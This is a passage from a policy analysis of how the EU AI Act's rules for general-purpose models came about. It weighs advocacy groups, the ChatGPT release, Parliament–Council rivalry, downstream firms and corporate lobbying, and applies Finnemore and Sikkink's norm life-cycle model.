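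The same exercise for the non-paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023 gives this:

| Demand in the non-paper | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No binding rules for models, only for uses | Not met |
| No two-tier approach | Not met |
| Codes of conduct as the main instrument | Partly: there is a code, but providers have legal duties with or without it |
| Compulsory model cards | Met, through the documentation duties |
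| A European body to help write guidelines and check compliance | Met: the AI Office |
| No sanctions at first | Partly: fines became possible a year after the duties began |
| Easy reporting of breaches, and publicity for them | Partly: companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, but it need not publish suspicions |
| **Total** | **2 met, 3 partly, 2 not** |

The figure is 70% for the rights brief and 50% for the three governments. Together with FLI's, these add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be shares of influence. FLI and the governments wanted opposite things, and each got at least half of what it wanted.

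The ranking is misleading too. Rights groups were among the least satisfied with the deal, yet their brief has the highest score. The brief set out broad principles, which a law can satisfy fairly easily, while FLI had written specific duties that a law can fail to include. Negotiators dropped Parliament's requirement to check training data for bias, but this lowers the score in the rights table by only half a point. The governments' score has the reverse problem, since the two demands they lost were the reason they wrote the paper.

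### Why a match is weak evidence

Even a perfect score would have several possible explanations. People inside the institutions may already have wanted the same thing. FLI credited Axel Voss with an early version of one proposal, and noted in its May paper that several parliamentary committees had already suggested amendments on general-purpose AI or approaches of their own. FLI may have influenced some of those committees, been influenced by them, or both.

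Advocates also adjust their requests to what seems achievable. For example, FLI may have numbered its articles to fit the French presidency's plans. A group that asks for what officials are about to do will look successful even if it changed nothing.

A common source can produce a match as well, as the Commission's high-risk requirements did for FLI's and the French presidency's articles.

The one documented reply from legislators to FLI came in April 2023, when twelve MEPs answered its pause letter. The rapporteurs had a first draft of the model rules before FLI published the letter, so the letter cannot have started that work.

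Better evidence of how much the advocates mattered probably exists in the comments that several governments made on the Slovenian draft between November 2021 and May 2022, when the French presidency reversed it. If those comments cited ALLAI or FLI, or borrowed their wording, they would link the advocates to the reversal. If the governments raised the problem on their own, the advocates would deserve less credit for the reversal, which was the most important change before ChatGPT.

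### Uuk, Mazzini and the effect of ChatGPT

If early advocacy mattered, the drafts should have begun to cover general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they should have moved towards what advocates had published. If ChatGPT was the cause, the drafts should have contained little about general-purpose AI before its release and changed suddenly afterwards.

Uuk defends a version of the first explanation. In his July 2026 article he writes that FLI and others spotted the gap in August 2021, and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". He doesn't claim there that FLI caused the rules, though his author's note credits him with helping to shape them. He works for FLI, so his account and the note are both self-reports, but the consultation responses and the Council's drafts confirm his dates.

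His history is less reliable after June 2023. He describes Parliament's position as a tiered regime, although Article 28b set the same main duties for every foundation model. He then goes straight to the December deal, leaving out the resistance of France, Germany and Italy. This makes it seem that the institutions adapted to a new technology with little opposition.

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the 2021 proposal inside the Commission, which he left in July 2024. In September 2025 he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that solid laws do not come from "alarmism and time pressure", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical newsletter essay that quotes the interview. In this account, ChatGPT's sudden success created huge pressure to act and fuelled apocalyptic scenarios. FLI's pause letter and a 2023 speech about the risk of extinction by the Commission's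 president, Ursula von der Leyen, were part of that climate. The Commission's and Parliament's terms were also ending in 2024, and everyone was keen to show voters a law.

Other critics still give simpler accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that Clegg, formerly Meta's head of global affairs, called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. That timing is right for the 2021 proposal but not for the model rules. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, also summarises Mazzini's interview, but he dates the ChatGPT launch that alarmed lawmakers to early 2024, after negotiators had reached a deal.

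The member states' ambassadors in the Council agreed on a text with rules for general-purpose AI twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not bring the subject into the law. That text delayed the requirements and exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses. It is the best available guide to what the Act might have contained without ChatGPT, and early advocacy can explain rules of about that strength. The much stricter Article 28b came after ChatGPT's release, from Parliament, which had still been putting the question off in February 2023.

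Mazzini's complaint about haste is more convincing for the upper tier. Less than ten weeks passed between the Commission's first suggestion of tiers and the deal, and negotiators cut the compute threshold by a factor of ten in the last ten days. In 2024 he told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that they had to decide very quickly how to tell the two tiers apart. He said that computation was the only fairly clear criterion and that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "played a key role in our thinking".

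This is the most direct testimony about the origin of any part of the upper tier, and it credits the American government. The Future Society and the Spanish presidency had both proposed using computation before Biden signed the order, so the order cannot have introduced the idea, though it may have settled the argument. The order also used the figure that a group of AI governance researchers had suggested that July, so some advocacy may have influenced the Act through the order, though nobody has documented this.

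Mazzini has a personal stake in his account, because the 2021 proposal was largely his work and later negotiators changed it substantially. His view has also hardened since 2024, when he described the two tiers calmly and praised the power to update the threshold. By September 2025 he doubted whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all. Dür warns that people reinterpret past events in light of their current views.

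Uuk and Mazzini both give FLI an important part in the outcome. Uuk credits it with an early and accurate warning, while Mazzini describes it as a source of alarm. Their agreement is weaker evidence of FLI's influence than it seems, because Uuk, as an advocate, has a reason to emphasise his organisation's foresight, and Mazzini, as a critic, has a reason to blame activists for a law he dislikes.

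### Parliament against Council, and the interests of downstream firms

If rivalry between the institutions shaped the Act, we would expect each institution to go further than the last and the final text to fall somewhere between their positions. Mazzini described something like this to Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, saying that Parliament and the Council kept adding complexity and obligations instead of refining the proposal. He also thought some policymakers paid too much attention to extreme and hypothetical risks.

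The pattern fits until June 2023. After that, negotiators mostly removed duties for ordinary models, including the bias checks and the general duty to reduce risks. The final text lies between the two positions on most points, as almost any compromise would. Rivalry helps explain why Parliament had something to trade away in December, but it can't explain why anyone first proposed duties on model makers.

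If the interests of downstream firms shaped the rules, the duty to give them information should have survived every round, and it did. The French draft, Parliament's Article 28b, the November 2023 compromise and the final law all contain it, and the Council's general approach had a version that depended on further rules. The duty also had wider support than any other. Industry associations accepted that model providers should share information, and even the three governments' non-paper made model cards compulsory.

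The prediction fails elsewhere. A company that sells a hiring tool gains little from tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so downstream interests do not explain the upper tier. Downstream companies also disagreed with each other. The small firms in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted duties on large providers, but most of the companies whose executives signed the June 2023 letter against Parliament's text also bought AI.

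Downstream interests and advocacy are also hard to separate, because advocates used those interests to make their case. FLI's paper of May 2022 cited ALLAI's argument on behalf of small companies, and the French presidency gave nearly the same reason for its redraft that month. A shared reason is better evidence of influence than a shared list of duties, but it is not conclusive, because an official comparing the Slovenian draft with the rest of the Act could have seen the same unfairness.

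### What organisations wanted before the argument began

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which help show what each side wanted before there was a draft law. The submissions came from companies, nonprofits, research institutes, labour unions and other non-state organisations located in the EU. The researchers expected the main conflict to be between innovation and protection. They expected companies to lean towards innovation because companies exist to make money, and organisations with other aims to lean towards protection. They also expected the gap to be wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector.

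They tested this with descriptive statistics and with regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor, such as being a company, while holding others constant. They had three main findings:

- Every type of organisation had concerns about AI and supported EU regulation with some mandatory requirements.
- Companies and business associations worried less about AI's downsides than the others did and preferred laxer rules.
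- This difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

The companies that opposed model rules in 2023 were therefore continuing a disagreement that predated ChatGPT and Mistral. The third finding also fits France and Germany, where governments defended start-ups they hoped would become national champions. It fits Italy less well, because no Italian company played a comparable part in the dispute.

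The study measures preferences, which don't show who got what they wanted. The consultation closed in June 2020, the month OpenAI released GPT-3, so few respondents could have had a view about duties for general-purpose models.

### Companies that wanted less

If corporate lobbying weakened the text, duties should have shrunk after companies gained access to decision-makers, and the companies should have been satisfied afterwards. The evidence that lobbying weakened the text is better than the evidence for any comparable claim about the advocates. It meets all three tests from the Round Table study: Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to heads of government, their main argument reappeared in the non-paper, and the timing fits.

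Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Mistral's Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and that Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis called it fine and said a lot of work had brought significant improvements "on the finish line". Both men had an incentive to reassure investors, but their statements are also what one would expect from companies that had got much of what they wanted.

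Corporate Europe Observatory also relies on meeting counts. In March 2024 it reported that 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It had reported 86% in November 2023, and the figures probably differ because the earlier count did not cover the whole year. Both figures show unequal access, but Dür cautions against inferring influence from activity. Groups sometimes lobby hard and lose, and officials sometimes give a powerful industry what it wants without being asked.

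Academic work on the lobbying is still at an early stage. In his undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang credits European start-ups with the retreat of late 2023. His supervisor gave the thesis 95 out of 100, but it has not had the outside review a journal article normally gets. Wang used process tracing and congruence analysis, which checks whether a theory's predictions match the facts of a case. He divided the events into three periods and drew on official documents, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports.

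The competing explanations he compares, such as the start-ups' access and credibility, are all reasons why the start-ups succeeded, so his design cannot show that something else caused the retreat. He also missed the Slovenian and French drafts because he started in June 2022. And he exaggerates the retreat, saying the deal only encouraged self-regulation for most models when it gave every provider binding duties.

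*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation from Lisbon, examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council. Padeiro interviewed policymakers there, which few others have done. But he states that he assumed lobbying had influence and set out to demonstrate it, so his study cannot test whether it did.

Negotiators also weakened the rules selectively. They kept the upper tier and lowered its threshold until it covered GPT-4 but no model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released. Companies that controlled the outcome would have removed that tier or raised its threshold. American developers, who had lobbied longest and spent most, ended up with the heaviest duties. Corporate lobbying therefore explains the lower tier's light duties fairly well but the upper tier hardly at all.

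This comparison may understate the advocates' influence relative to that of the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory investigates companies, so the public record contains far more about Mistral's dinners and Aleph Alpha's meetings than about FLI's conversations with MEPs.

### What would have changed without the advocates

On the available evidence, advocates probably had more effect on whether legislators took up general-purpose AI than on the rules they adopted. They identified the problem early, and by the time ChatGPT made it urgent they had definitions, draft articles and arguments that legislators could use. Without the advocates, Parliament would very likely still have regulated foundation models in 2023 because of ChatGPT. But it might have started later and with less idea of what to write, and the deadline was tight enough for a few months' delay to matter.

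Demands that only advocates supported did badly. Certification by an outside body before release had no strong backing among companies or governments, and FLI never got it into any of the institutions' main texts. Duties survived when groups with votes or money also wanted them, such as the duty to give information to downstream firms.

Advocacy's influence is hardest to judge for the upper tier. The tier's closest published model was The Future Society's blueprint of September 2023, but the Digital Services Act already had the same two-level structure, and the US executive order included a numerical threshold. Parliament was already committed to binding rules in the final weeks, so the letters to Berlin and Paris may have done little beyond making a failed deal more politically damaging. Negotiators rejected FLI's idea of duties for all developers in favour of a narrower version for the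 most capable models, which was still a reasonable result for a group mainly worried about catastrophic risks.

### Norm entrepreneurs

Political scientists have a standard model for campaigns of this kind. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norm entrepreneurs are people or groups who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Here, the proposed norm was that governments should hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for its safety, even if the developer specifies no use for it.

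Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Entrepreneurs promote the norm, and some governments take it up.
2. **Cascade.** Once a critical mass has accepted it, agreement spreads quickly.
3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Norm emergence fits the case well. According to *Finnemore and Sikkink*, adambrown.info's notes on the article, norm entrepreneurs use existing organisations and norms as a platform and frame their issue to reach a wider audience. FLI borrowed "reasonably foreseeable use" from product-safety law and asked developers to foresee misuse as well. ALLAI presented duties on mostly American developers as protection for small European companies, a framing that appealed to people with no interest in AI safety.

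The model also gives a way to recognise a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still used land mines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do if no norm against them were emerging. The non-paper can be read similarly. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models, but they still proposed compulsory model cards and called their plan "mandatory" self-regulation. By November 2023, opponents of the rules evidently felt they had to offer some form of accountability.

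The cascade stage fits the AI Act badly. In a cascade, governments adopt a norm one after another under international pressure, even when no domestic coalition demands it. The AI Act was a single law that needed a qualified majority and took effect in 27 countries at once. France voted in favour while Macron was still complaining about the deal, so its vote is poor evidence that it had accepted the norm. The American executive order and the G7's voluntary principles came out in the same autumn, but if Mazzini is right, Washington was influencing Brussels at that point.

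Later work on norm cascades shows why a cascade was difficult in the EU. The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied the 1997 treaty against land mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. She argues that nonprofits and leading states can engineer a cascade even when great powers object, and that the opposition can help the norm take off. Supporters of those treaties could go ahead without the United States, Russia or China. But France and Germany could block the AI Act if a few more governments joined them, so its supporters had to compromise with their opponents before the norm could become law.

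The norm has clearly not been internalised. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold, and the man who led the drafting of the original proposal doubts that the EU should regulate AI technology at all. But when the EU reopened the Act in 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission had proposed from the start, and left the duties on model makers almost unchanged.
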